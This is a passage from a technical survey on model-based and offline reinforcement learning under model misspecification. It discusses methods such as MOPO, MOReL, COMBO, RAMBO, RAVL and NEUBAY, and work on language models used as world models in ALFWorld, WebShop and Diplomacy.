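where d^π now counts how often the policy visits each pair in the long run, without discounting. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss in log probability from predicting with p_θ instead of the true p. This is the ordinary fitting objective, with the policy's own visits as weights.

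They prove that at least one such pair of policy and model exists when states and actions are finite and some regularity conditions hold. To compute one, they add a small bonus for randomness, which gives each model a single best policy that changes smoothly with θ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resting policy performs well. It also assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, so an agent may neglect an action but can't permanently avoid a region of states.

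*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats a wrong model class as the normal case for neural networks and ensembles. This is strictly true, since a network can rarely represent the exact dynamics. How much harm this does depends on how closely the network can approximate them, and for a large network, actions that the agent never tries are probably the bigger problem.

### Settling on the wrong model, or never settling

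Refitting may never settle. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify what can happen when an agent has two models, neither of which has to be true. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to its current probability and acts as though that model were correct. The agent therefore explores to some extent as long as it remains unsure.

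One of their illustrations is a firm choosing between a high and a low price. The numbers below are a simple version, in which the low price is truly better:

| | Revenue at the high price | Revenue at the low price | Recommended price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 6 | low |
| Model A | 5 | 4 | high |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | low |
| Model C | 8 | 6 | high |
| Model D | 5 | 9 | low |

Suppose the firm is choosing between models A and B. Sales at the high price fit A, under which the high price is best, and sales at the low price fit B, under which the low price is best. When one model fits the data better, the firm charges the price that is best under that model, and the resulting sales add to the evidence for it. The firm eventually locks into one of the two prices by chance. If it locks into the high price, it loses 1 in every period from then on.

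With C and D, by contrast, sales at the high price contradict C and fit D, so the firm moves to the low price. Sales there contradict D and fit C, so it moves back. The firm keeps switching forever, even though demand never changes. In either case, its total losses can grow in proportion to time, whereas with a correct model class, a learner's average loss per period would shrink toward zero.

These cases show the same asymmetry as the delivery routes. Models A and B each underrate the price they don't recommend, so the firm never collects enough of the data that would correct them. Models C and D each overrate the price they do recommend, so the firm discovers the error every time it follows the recommendation. Dai and colleagues also describe a more stable case, in which one model fits better at both prices and is always selected, though it may still recommend the wrong price.

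### Refitting a robot's video model

Current robotics work applies the same loop to video generators. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with a policy network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They record real episodes with this policy, train a video generator on them, and improve the policy entirely inside the generator. Then they record more episodes with the improved policy, refit the generator once, and continue training the policy.

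They compared several ways of collecting the data for the video model on two of the four groups of tasks in LIBERO:

| Real episodes used to train the video model | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

Adding 1,000 episodes of the old kind raised success by only 1.7 percentage points, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy raised it by 6.7. The last two rows use the same amount of data, so this difference is good evidence that the source of the data matters. Still, most of the improvement over the starting policy came before any refitting.

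The training curves also show that the refit reduced the video model's overestimate of the policy's success. Before the refit, success inside the video model could keep rising while success in the real test environment lagged behind. Afterward, the two moved closer together.

Across all four groups of tasks, the full method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning without a model reached 44.6% with the same 2,500 real episodes. On physical robots, success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one. These robot tests don't separate the effect of refitting from that of the method's other features. Because the new episodes come only from the improved policy, refitting is less likely to correct the model where it wrongly predicts that a movement will fail. Jiang and colleagues don't give a formal bound on how far their policy may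 fall short of the best one.

### Choosing where to explore

Many agents guard against model errors by avoiding actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. If such an agent also collects the data for refitting, it deliberately underrates unfamiliar actions and then never tests them. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the acquisition blind spot.

RECON is a method for agents that learn to imitate an expert. It trains two policies with one shared world model. The main policy is cautious and is the only one deployed. A separate explorer earns a bonus for reaching states where an ensemble of models disagrees, but only to the extent that the main policy could recover from there. RECON estimates this by running the main policy for five steps in the world model and checking whether its behavior looks like the expert's again. The explorer acts in short bursts that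 total 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode.

The most informative comparison is with CMIL, an earlier method that trains its deployed policy in the same cautious way but uses that policy to collect all the data. With equal amounts of real interaction, Chen and colleagues' method succeeded 100% of the time in a maze, compared with 41.3% for CMIL, and 70% of the time in closing a faucet, compared with 30%. It did slightly worse than CMIL in pressing a handle, at 70% compared with 75%, and both methods rarely succeeded at hammering. Each method was trained only three times, so the small differences mean little.

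More accurate predictions didn't reliably make the policy more successful. The model's 15-step prediction error on the expert's paths fell by 24% in the handle task, where the policy did slightly worse, and by only 7% in the faucet task, where it did much better. An average over the expert's path may miss the few states where recovery matters.

When disagreement alone was rewarded, without the recovery condition, performance declined later in training, most clearly in the maze and in a walking task. RECON uses the expert's demonstrations to identify which unfamiliar states are worth visiting, much as Ross and Bagnell's algorithm uses a good exploration distribution. RECON will therefore probably not discover a better way of acting that is far from anything the expert does.

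### Repairing a model without acting

Sometimes nobody can collect new data because a trial would be dangerous or too expensive. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to compare two imagined transitions and choose the more realistic one. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p₀ and p₁, the method takes the chance that a person prefers the first to be

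p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more likely. For example, if a person prefers a transition with probability 0.1 over one with probability 0.4, the model gave that choice only a 20% chance, so training raises the first probability relative to the second.

People comparing simulated robots need to be asked which one behaves more realistically. If they are asked which of two robots did better in a maze, they might choose one that passed through a wall because it arrived sooner. Their answers would then reinforce the error that the planner is exploiting.

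Comparisons carry much less information than real transitions. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy it reached with 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and concentrates its comparisons where the members of an ensemble disagree. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of transitions predicted correctly rose from 83.8% to 96.5% in 5-by-5 mazes and from 87.6% to 97.2% in 10-by-10 mazes. Spreading the comparisons evenly raised it to only 89.7% and 93.2%, respectively. In the puzzle game Sokoban, targeted comparisons improved the trained model, while evenly spread ones made it worse.

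In principle this method can also correct underrated actions, because it picks actions at random rather than using the planner's choices. A person can point out that the model treats an open corridor as blocked, even if no planner would ever choose that route.

The evidence is still preliminary. A program that knew the true dynamics supplied all the answers, and the main tests measured prediction accuracy, not how well a planner performed with the repaired model. The method also suits only errors that people can see. Someone watching an imagined delivery would notice a van driving through a wall, but not that the model predicted 12 minutes for a lane that takes 32.

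## Offline reinforcement learning, where the model cannot be corrected

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy from a fixed dataset and can't act in the environment until the policy is finished. Before then, it can't try plans that its model overrates and use the results to correct the model. A hospital, for example, can't test a treatment policy on patients just to find out where its model is wrong.

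All four earlier failures can still occur, and they are harder to notice. Before deployment, a new policy's return can only be predicted, and the prediction is high both for a good policy and for one that exploits the model. Held-out data can't tell the two apart, because it came from the same behaviour policy as the training data and has the same gaps and biases.

Engineers can try off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's value from an old policy's data. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues, who argue that this method and held-out error are both unreliable under distribution shift. They instead choose among candidate models by running a small number of real trials, which a strictly offline agent cannot do.

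### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how badly standard methods cope with a fixed dataset. They used DDPG, a method that has no world model. It learns a function Q(s,a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. Each recorded transition updates this estimate:

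Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q(s', π(s'))

The dataset supplies the state s, action a, reward r and next state s', but the new policy chooses the next action, π(s'). If the dataset doesn't include that action in a state like s', its estimated value is a guess. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. Training moves the policy toward actions with high Q, so it favors actions whose values are overestimated, and the update then carries those overestimates back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, overestimating an unseen action by 50 raises the estimated value of the step before it by 49.5 and that of a step 100 earlier by about 18.

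*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019) tested DDPG agents trained on three datasets for the simulated one-legged hopper. In one test, two agents learned side by side from identical data with the same algorithm, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The agent that didn't act performed much worse in every trial. A large and varied dataset didn't prevent the problem. An agent trained on an expert's demonstrations soon switched to actions the expert never took, and failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the algorithms of the time also did worse on several Atari games than the policy that had collected the data.

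This result applies to world models too. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning with a table of values, trained on a fixed dataset, finds the best policy for a model built by counting the dataset's transitions. If an action is missing from the data, this implicit model ends the episode and gives the action its initial value in the table.

Their remedy restricts the agent to actions that resemble the recorded ones. In a finite environment without randomness, the tabular version provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset. But the restriction also rules out better actions that don't resemble any in the dataset.

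### MOPO's penalty for model error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) designed MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) to let an agent go beyond its training data when the likely gain was worth the risk. Like MBPO, it trains a policy inside a learned model, but it lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong.

The method starts from an exact formula for the error in a policy's predicted return. Let J(π) be the policy's true return, Ĵ(π) its return in the model, and V its true value function. Then

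Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Ê[G(s,a)]

where Ê adds up discounted values along the policy's rollouts in the model and averages over those rollouts. G is the difference that value-aware training tries to make small: the average of V over the model's next states minus its average over the true ones. Nobody can compute it offline, because the true dynamics and V are unknown, but it has a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ). So if u(s,a) is at least the probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, G can't exceed u(s,a)/(1−γ) in size. MOPO therefore trains on the reward

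r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a), with λ = γ/(1−γ)

A policy's return under this reward is never higher than its true return. The policy π̂ that maximises it satisfies, for every other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ Ê[u(s,a)]

where Ê now follows π. The factor of 2 appears because π pays the penalty once, and the model may also have underrated π by as much again.

Ross and Bagnell's bound for fitting a model once could be infinite if the planner chose a road missing from the logs. The right-hand side of MOPO's bound doesn't include the planner's own choice, because the penalty already accounts for its risk. The behaviour policy usually has a small u, so MOPO should do at least about as well as the old drivers.

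The guarantee depends on u being a true upper bound, which nobody can check from the log. The theoretical penalty is also severe. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so the penalty for misplacing 1% of the probability is almost as large as the maximum reward for one step. In practice, MOPO uses several networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation, takes the largest standard deviation as u, and lets the engineer choose λ. This penalises random outcomes as well as poorly known ones. Later methods of this kind typically use the disagreement between networks, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

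Suppose the courier company chooses among three routes for one delivery. The model predicts success rates of 80% for the usual route, 86% for a side street that drivers sometimes took, and 95% for a lane that nobody used. The possible errors are 1, 2 and 20 percentage points. The penalised scores are:

| λ | Usual route | Side street | Unused lane | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 86 | 95 | lane |
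| 1 | 79 | 84 | 75 | side street |
| 10 | 70 | 66 | −105 | usual route |

Since u here bounds the error in the success rate itself, λ = 1 gives true lower bounds on that rate. Suppose the side street's true success rate is 85%, and the penalty makes the planner choose it over the lane. This gains 9 points if the lane's true rate is 76%, but loses 13 if it is 98%. We can't tell from the log which is true.

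MOPO successfully went beyond its data in a test with a simulated half cheetah. The dataset came from an agent learning to run, and Yu, Thomas and colleagues changed the reward so that the cheetah also had to jump. The best episode in the dataset scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO, which has no penalty.

### MOReL's absorbing state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. Their method labels a state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the model's error there is at most α, and "unknown" otherwise. Planning then uses a changed model:

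- After a known pair, the next state comes from p̂(s'|s,a), as usual.
- After an unknown pair, the next state is HALT, which the agent can never leave and where every step earns −κ.

With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, entering HALT brings a total penalty of about 100. The practical version of MOReL can't guarantee anything about the model's error, so it labels a state-action pair unknown when any two networks in an ensemble make predictions that differ by more than a set threshold, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. In the courier example, a threshold of 5 points would rule out the lane, however good it looked, and leave the other two scores unchanged. MOPO would let a van take one doubtful road if the rest of the trip made up for it, whereas MOReL would end the trip at that road.

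Kidambi and colleagues also bound how far the result can fall short of the best policy. Let T be the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown pair. With ample data, perfect planning and rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall is at most

2/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ]

At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1.3 if the best policy stays in the known region for 500 steps. If it leaves after 10, the bound is 181 out of a possible 200, which guarantees almost nothing. Provably, no offline method can do much better in the worst case, so the limitation comes from the data.

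Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts at unknown pairs but gives the final state a reward of zero.

### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

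MOPO and MOReL are only as good as their estimates of where the model is wrong, and neural networks can be wrong and confident at once. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, found these estimates inaccurate in some tasks and applied the pessimism to the value function instead. COMBO trains Q to minimise

β × (average Q on model rollouts − average Q on real data) + ½ × average of (Q(s,a) − target)²

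The first term lowers the average value of state-action pairs that appear in rollouts and raises the average value of those in the dataset. The second term fits Q to a mix of real and imagined transitions, using the right side of DDPG's update as the target. If the policy stays close to the data, the two averages in the first term nearly cancel. If it moves away from the data, its imagined steps lose value, even if the predictions of every network in an ensemble would have matched.

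Yu, Kumar and colleagues also object that engineers usually choose settings such as λ by testing policies in the real environment, which defeats the purpose of learning offline. They choose β using only the dataset and the model, picking the value that makes the first term's difference smallest.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn the problem into a game between the policy and the model:

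max over π of [ min over p̂ in M of Ĵ(π) ]

M is the set of models whose predictions on the dataset stay close, on average, to those of the best-fitting model. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model so that the policy does worse in it. The unused lane appears in no logged trips, so the model can predict that the lane is always blocked, but on the usual route it must still predict what the drivers recorded. As long as M contains the true dynamics, the lowest return that any model in M predicts for the policy is a lower bound on the policy's real return. RAMBO only approximates this minimum, because nobody knows how to find it exactly.

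Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that pessimistic methods gain robustness by giving up the chance to generalise beyond the data.

### The edge-of-reach problem

These methods are based on the idea that an offline agent fails because it exploits errors in its model. If so, it should do best with a perfect model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

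Sims and colleagues used D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets on which random play scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The learned-model scores came from MOBILE, one of the best methods that penalize model uncertainty. With the true dynamics, there is no model uncertainty and every such penalty is zero, so one set of runs represents all of these methods. When the true dynamics replaced the learned model, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on one hopper dataset and from 115.2 to 7.7 on a two-legged walker dataset. It dropped by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure, but the half cheetah's score hardly changed on two of its three datasets.

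The cause is the short rollouts that these methods adopted from MBPO. Suppose the courier company's rollouts start at logged places and last five roads, and a village lies exactly five roads from the nearest logged place. An imagined van can then reach the village only on its last step. Training uses the village's estimated value to update the value of the road before it, but no rollout continues from the village, so nothing corrects the village's own value. If that value starts too high, the policy learns to drive toward the village, and the error spreads to other places. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the final step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier.

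They confirmed this in a small environment where an agent moves around a plane. With exact dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. They solved the problem by correcting the values of these states alone, which made up 0.4% of states during training.

Their practical remedy, called RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest in each update:

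Qₙ(s,a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s', π(s'))

Value functions tend to disagree about states that training never updates, so their minimum is low there. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored 107.2 and 103.5 on the two datasets above. With learned dynamics, it did about as well as the best penalty methods.

This is strong evidence that a penalty's success doesn't prove the agent was exploiting its model. A penalty for uncertainty also lowers the value of states far from the data, where edge-of-reach states usually lie, so it can fix the edge-of-reach problem even if it was meant to prevent model exploitation. Sims and colleagues also checked the rewards the learned models predicted during training. These rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the inflated values, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

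A test with a perfect model can't measure the harm an imperfect one does, so the experiment doesn't show that model exploitation is rare or harmless. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are very accurate on the main offline benchmarks, and they treat model error as a separate problem that may matter more elsewhere. Ha and Schmidhuber's vanishing fireballs were certainly an error in the model, and their controller had no value function to mislead it because it was scored on whole imagined games.

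### Long rollouts and less pessimism

If short rollouts put too much weight on untrained values, longer ones should help. Over H imagined steps, the update's target is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴQ

At γ = 0.99, the weight on Q is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. However, the model's own errors have longer to accumulate over 256 steps.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues use long rollouts and drop the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, treats its ensemble of models as a sample of possible environments and maximises the policy's average return over them, whereas RAMBO considers the worst case. Each rollout uses one model throughout, and the policy's actions depend on what has happened so far. The policy can therefore learn to try something uncertain and then adjust.

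A choice between two slot machines shows the difference between penalizing uncertainty and exploring. The first machine pays out half the time, and the dataset contains no plays on the second. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent always plays the first and wins about 50 times in 100. Another agent tries the second machine ten times and then keeps playing whichever is better. This agent wins about 46 times if the second machine pays out 10% of the time, and about 90 times if it pays out 90% of the time. Trying the second machine therefore risks about 4 wins for a possible gain of about 40, but it means exploring after deployment, which a hospital may want to avoid.

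NEUBAY still uses uncertainty, but to stop rollouts rather than as a penalty. A rollout ends when the ensemble's models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, often after 64 to 512 steps. With a stricter limit, rollouts ended much sooner and the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because the value estimates became far too high, as Sims and colleagues would predict.

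On those tasks, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, compared with 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for VIPO, a pessimistic method from 2025 that scored highest. NEUBAY trailed by more when robots had to find their way through mazes, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best pessimistic model-based method. It set new records on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets but on only 3 of 15 that covered a narrow range of decent behavior. This fits the slot machine example, since there is more to gain from trying something else when the data come from a poor policy.

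Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average on the walking and running tasks, while a large one lowered it to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so the right amount of pessimism depends on the dataset. The researchers chose two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which they say is common practice and is also done for the competing methods. The scores therefore show what these methods can achieve with good settings. A hospital that has only its records couldn't test policies this way and would probably do worse.

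*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes long rollouts more accurate by predicting ten steps at once, so a 100-step rollout takes only ten predictions. Its method, MAC, has no uncertainty penalty. It trains a network to imitate the dataset's action sequences, samples a few dozen candidates from that network, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. MAC is still cautious, because it chooses only among sequences that resemble the data.

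They tested MAC on long simulated tasks, with up to 100 million recorded steps of data. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | MAC | Best earlier method with a model | Best method without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large button puzzle | 99 | 1 | 91 |
| Arranging eight cubes | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0 | 0 | 82 |

MOPO scored 0 on all three. Park and colleagues attribute the maze result to the difficulty of modeling the sudden changes in motion when feet touch the ground.

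Another test suggests that the limited search matters. Training the policy to raise the estimated value directly, instead of picking the best of the sampled sequences, reduced success at arranging two cubes from 50% to 2%. We would expect this drop if a harder search found more errors in the model or the value function, but the change may also have made the policy harder to train.

### Why an ensemble misses hidden causes

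None of these methods would help the courier company, because its log omits the ice. The log covers the fast route so well that a hundred networks trained on it would all predict a success rate close to 88.5%, instead of the true 62.5%. Their predictions would barely differ, so a penalty based on their disagreement would be almost zero. MOReL would label the route known, and RAMBO's model would have to keep its prediction close to 88.5% because the data are so plentiful.

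MOPO's original penalty would make the problem slightly worse. The outcome of a delivery that succeeds 88.5% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.40 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, so the fast route would get the smaller penalty.

The penalty can miss errors in predicting other people's reactions in the same way. In the narrow lane, the networks would all predict the same outcome when a van gives way, and they would all be wrong once motorists had learned that it always does.

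Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, give this missing uncertainty a name and a place in a formula. They consider every "world" w that would have produced the same log, where a world specifies the hidden conditions, how the old policy reacted to them, and what followed. If θ stands for the parameters of a value model within a world, the variance of an estimated value Q splits into three parts:

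Var(Q) = E_w[ E_θ Var(Q|θ,w) + Var_θ E(Q|θ,w) ] + Var_w E(Q|w)

The term E_θ Var(Q|θ,w) is ordinary randomness, and Var_θ E(Q|θ,w) is uncertainty from limited data, which ensembles try to measure. The last term, which Pace and colleagues call delphic uncertainty, is the disagreement between worlds that fit the logged data equally well, and it stays the same size even with unlimited data.

To estimate it, they train several models that each include a hidden variable, with different assumptions about that variable, and measure the variance in the models' value estimates for a new policy. They then subtract a multiple of this variance from the value targets. They report better policies in a simulation of sepsis treatment and on real health records.

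The planner's choice depends on which worlds the engineers include. With no assumptions beyond the log, the fast route's success rate could, as before, be anywhere from 44.25% to 94.25%, and by the same reasoning the slow route's could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A planner that compared the worst cases would still take the fast route, because 44.25% is higher than 40%. But if the engineers know that road conditions don't affect the slow route, its success rate is 80% in every world, and the same planner takes the slow route.

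## Language models as world models for planning

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a log that engineers can inspect, but a language model may have learned how the world responds to actions from a vast amount of text, an agent's recorded sessions, or both. It matters whose actions the training data describes, because a planner will use the model to evaluate different actions.

### Whose behavior the model has learned

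The simplest approach is to prompt a pretrained model, which has learned from text describing people's actions. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tests this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores by typing commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the simulator's exact response 65% of the time without examples and 77% with three.

Developers can also fine-tune a language model on an agent's logs. Li, Wang and colleagues recorded 40,000 sessions of GPT-4o acting in ALFWorld, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict ALFWorld's response to each action. The Qwen model's predictions were exactly right 99.9% of the time. GPT-4o is the behaviour policy, although the Qwen model also keeps much of what it learned earlier from text. In other projects, the logs come from human players or from the agent that will use the predictions.

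A third arrangement uses the language model as the environment in which another agent trains. The model receives each of the agent's actions, generates the response a website or an office program might give, and often determines whether the agent completed its task. Because the agent chooses the actions, the training data reflects its current policy, unlike a fixed log. But the responses depend on what the model learned earlier from other people's behavior, and no real results correct them.

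### An agent that takes its own choices as evidence

One language model can predict both actions and observations, so it can imitate an expert and anticipate the results. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show how this goes wrong in *Shaking the foundations*. In a record of an expert at work, each action is evidence about what the expert knew. The model's own actions are not, because the model didn't have the expert's knowledge when it acted. If it treats its own actions like the expert's, it will infer hidden facts from its own guesses.

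One of their examples has five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model learns from many records of the expert's play, in which the best machine varies, and then has to play without being told which one is best.

Suppose the model picks machine 3 and loses. The loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, but an expert would be six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it were the best. If the model treats its own pick as an expert's, the two factors combine to 2 to 1 in favor of machine 3, and its probability of being the best rises from 20% to 33%. Counting only the loss, it should fall to 8%. After five straight losses on machine 3, the model would put the probability at 89%, when it should be about 0.1%.

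Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. For an action that the model watched an expert take, the right update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ,a)

For an action that the model chose itself, it is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ,a)

The remedy is to drop the factor P(a|θ), so that the agent learns from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-play runs with the factor and three without it. With the factor, the agent settled on a bad machine in two runs. Without it, the agent explored more and was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

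A neural network usually can't drop one factor from its predictions, so the correction has to come from training. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act while an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what he would have done at each point. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the session continues from the action the agent took. The agent therefore sees many of its own mistakes followed by their consequences.

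This doesn't work with recorded demonstrations alone. If the agent picks a different action from the recorded one, the record doesn't contain what would have followed. Another record that begins with the agent's action may come from a case where a different machine was best. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of plays would have this problem, so one needs assumptions about the hidden fact, as with the ice.

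The error is small when observations soon reveal the hidden fact, which Ortega and colleagues expect in many domains. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the error because it treats an action as something the agent sets, not as data to explain. Today's language agents get a lot of this training, so they are probably less prone to the error than models trained only to imitate text.

Wrong predictions can persist in a similar way. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes an agent that expects a door to open, doesn't check, and keeps planning as though it had opened. The paper adds a small network, trained on real transitions, to check the language model's predictions. Success on four planning benchmarks was 83.8% with this check, compared with 66.8% for a language agent that replans without it. But in most of the test, a program calibrated on GPT-4o-mini's behavior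 stood in for the language model, so the gain depends partly on how that program responds to corrections.

### Replaying plans in the real environment

GPT-4o acted on the same text that the fine-tuned model reads, so its actions shouldn't reveal any hidden facts. Li, Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether a model trained on GPT-4o's sessions would work for other agents.

They let seven agents, including GPT-4o itself, attempt tasks inside the model, and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. An agent can't adjust its actions during a replay, so one wrong prediction early on can ruin everything after it. Besides ALFWorld, they used SciWorld (simulated science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online store). With the fine-tuned Qwen model, the average success rates were:

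| Environment | Acting directly in the real environment | Inside the model | Replayed in the real environment | Replayed ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The last column divides one average by another, which gives more weight to successful agents. In WebShop, the plain average of the seven agents' individual ratios is only 0.59. The weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded 6% of the time when it shopped directly and 1% in replay.

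Plans made with the model mostly still worked when replayed in the first three environments. On average, the model also did not overestimate success by much, except in TextWorld, where it predicted that almost every plan would succeed and about 8% failed when replayed. However, the agents were only trying to complete the tasks and did not search through many plans for the one the model rated highest. Such a search could find more of the model's errors.

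WebShop's lower ratio seems to come from the search results, which the world model has to invent for a large catalogue it has never seen in full. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Unfamiliar agents explain little of the problem, since GPT-4o produced the training data and still had a lower ratio than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 0.82.

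They also tested whether training on more varied behavior makes the model work for more agents. One SciWorld model learned from 4,000 GPT-4o sessions, and another from 1,000 sessions each by GPT-4o and three other agents. They then compared the two models on four agents that had supplied no data to either:

| Agent | Ratio with the GPT-4o data | Ratio with the mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 |
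| GPT-4-turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that diverse behavior is crucial. The idea is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The results support it for GPT-4o-mini, which often acts in ways that GPT-4o wouldn't. But the success rate in replay barely changed for the four agents together, from 33.3% to 33.7%, and it fell slightly for the four agents that supplied the mixed data, from 40.4% to 38.6%.

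An imperfect world model can still be useful for checking one important step. A purchase in WebShop ends the task, so Li, Wang and colleagues had each agent use the model to predict whether a purchase would succeed, and keep shopping if the model predicted failure. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo reached only 25.6%. They suggest that repeated checks push the agent into unfamiliar behavior. More checks also give the model more chances to wrongly approve a bad purchase.

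### Predicting a board when other players are moving

In all of these environments, only the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in settings where many people act at once.

Their first setting is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centers. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. The rules involve no chance, so the current board and everyone's orders determine the next board. The second setting is Polymarket, where people bet on future events by trading shares. A share's price, between 0 and 1, roughly indicates how likely traders think the event is.

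The Diplomacy data come from human games played online without messaging, and the Polymarket data come from real trades. The behaviour policy therefore combines the policies of thousands of people, and each record mixes the choices of the player or trader the model is meant to advise with those of everyone else.

Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 20,000 examples from each setting. In half of the examples, the model received every participant's actions, and in the other half only the agent's own. They also prompted two versions of GPT-6 without fine-tuning. The share of Diplomacy boards that each model predicted exactly was:

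| Model | All players' orders given | Only the agent's orders given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | 29.1% | 6.7% |

Most of the difficulty is in the movement phases, where units block, attack and support one another. There, Qwen3-8B fell from 30.8% to 1.8%. It did no better than a simple rule that carries out the agent's own orders and leaves everyone else's units in place.

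More training data helped the models learn the rules much more than it helped them predict what the other players would do. Going from 5,000 to 320,000 training examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 48.9% to 88.4% when it was given every player's orders. When it was given only the agent's orders, its score rose from 16.2% to 25.4%, and in movement phases it never exceeded 2%. Showing the model earlier phases helped only a little. Training it to write out the other players' orders before predicting the board also helped only a little, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 20.8% to 22.9%. In a separate set of games where players could negotiate, adding the messages the agent had sent and received made no difference to a fine-tuned model's score.

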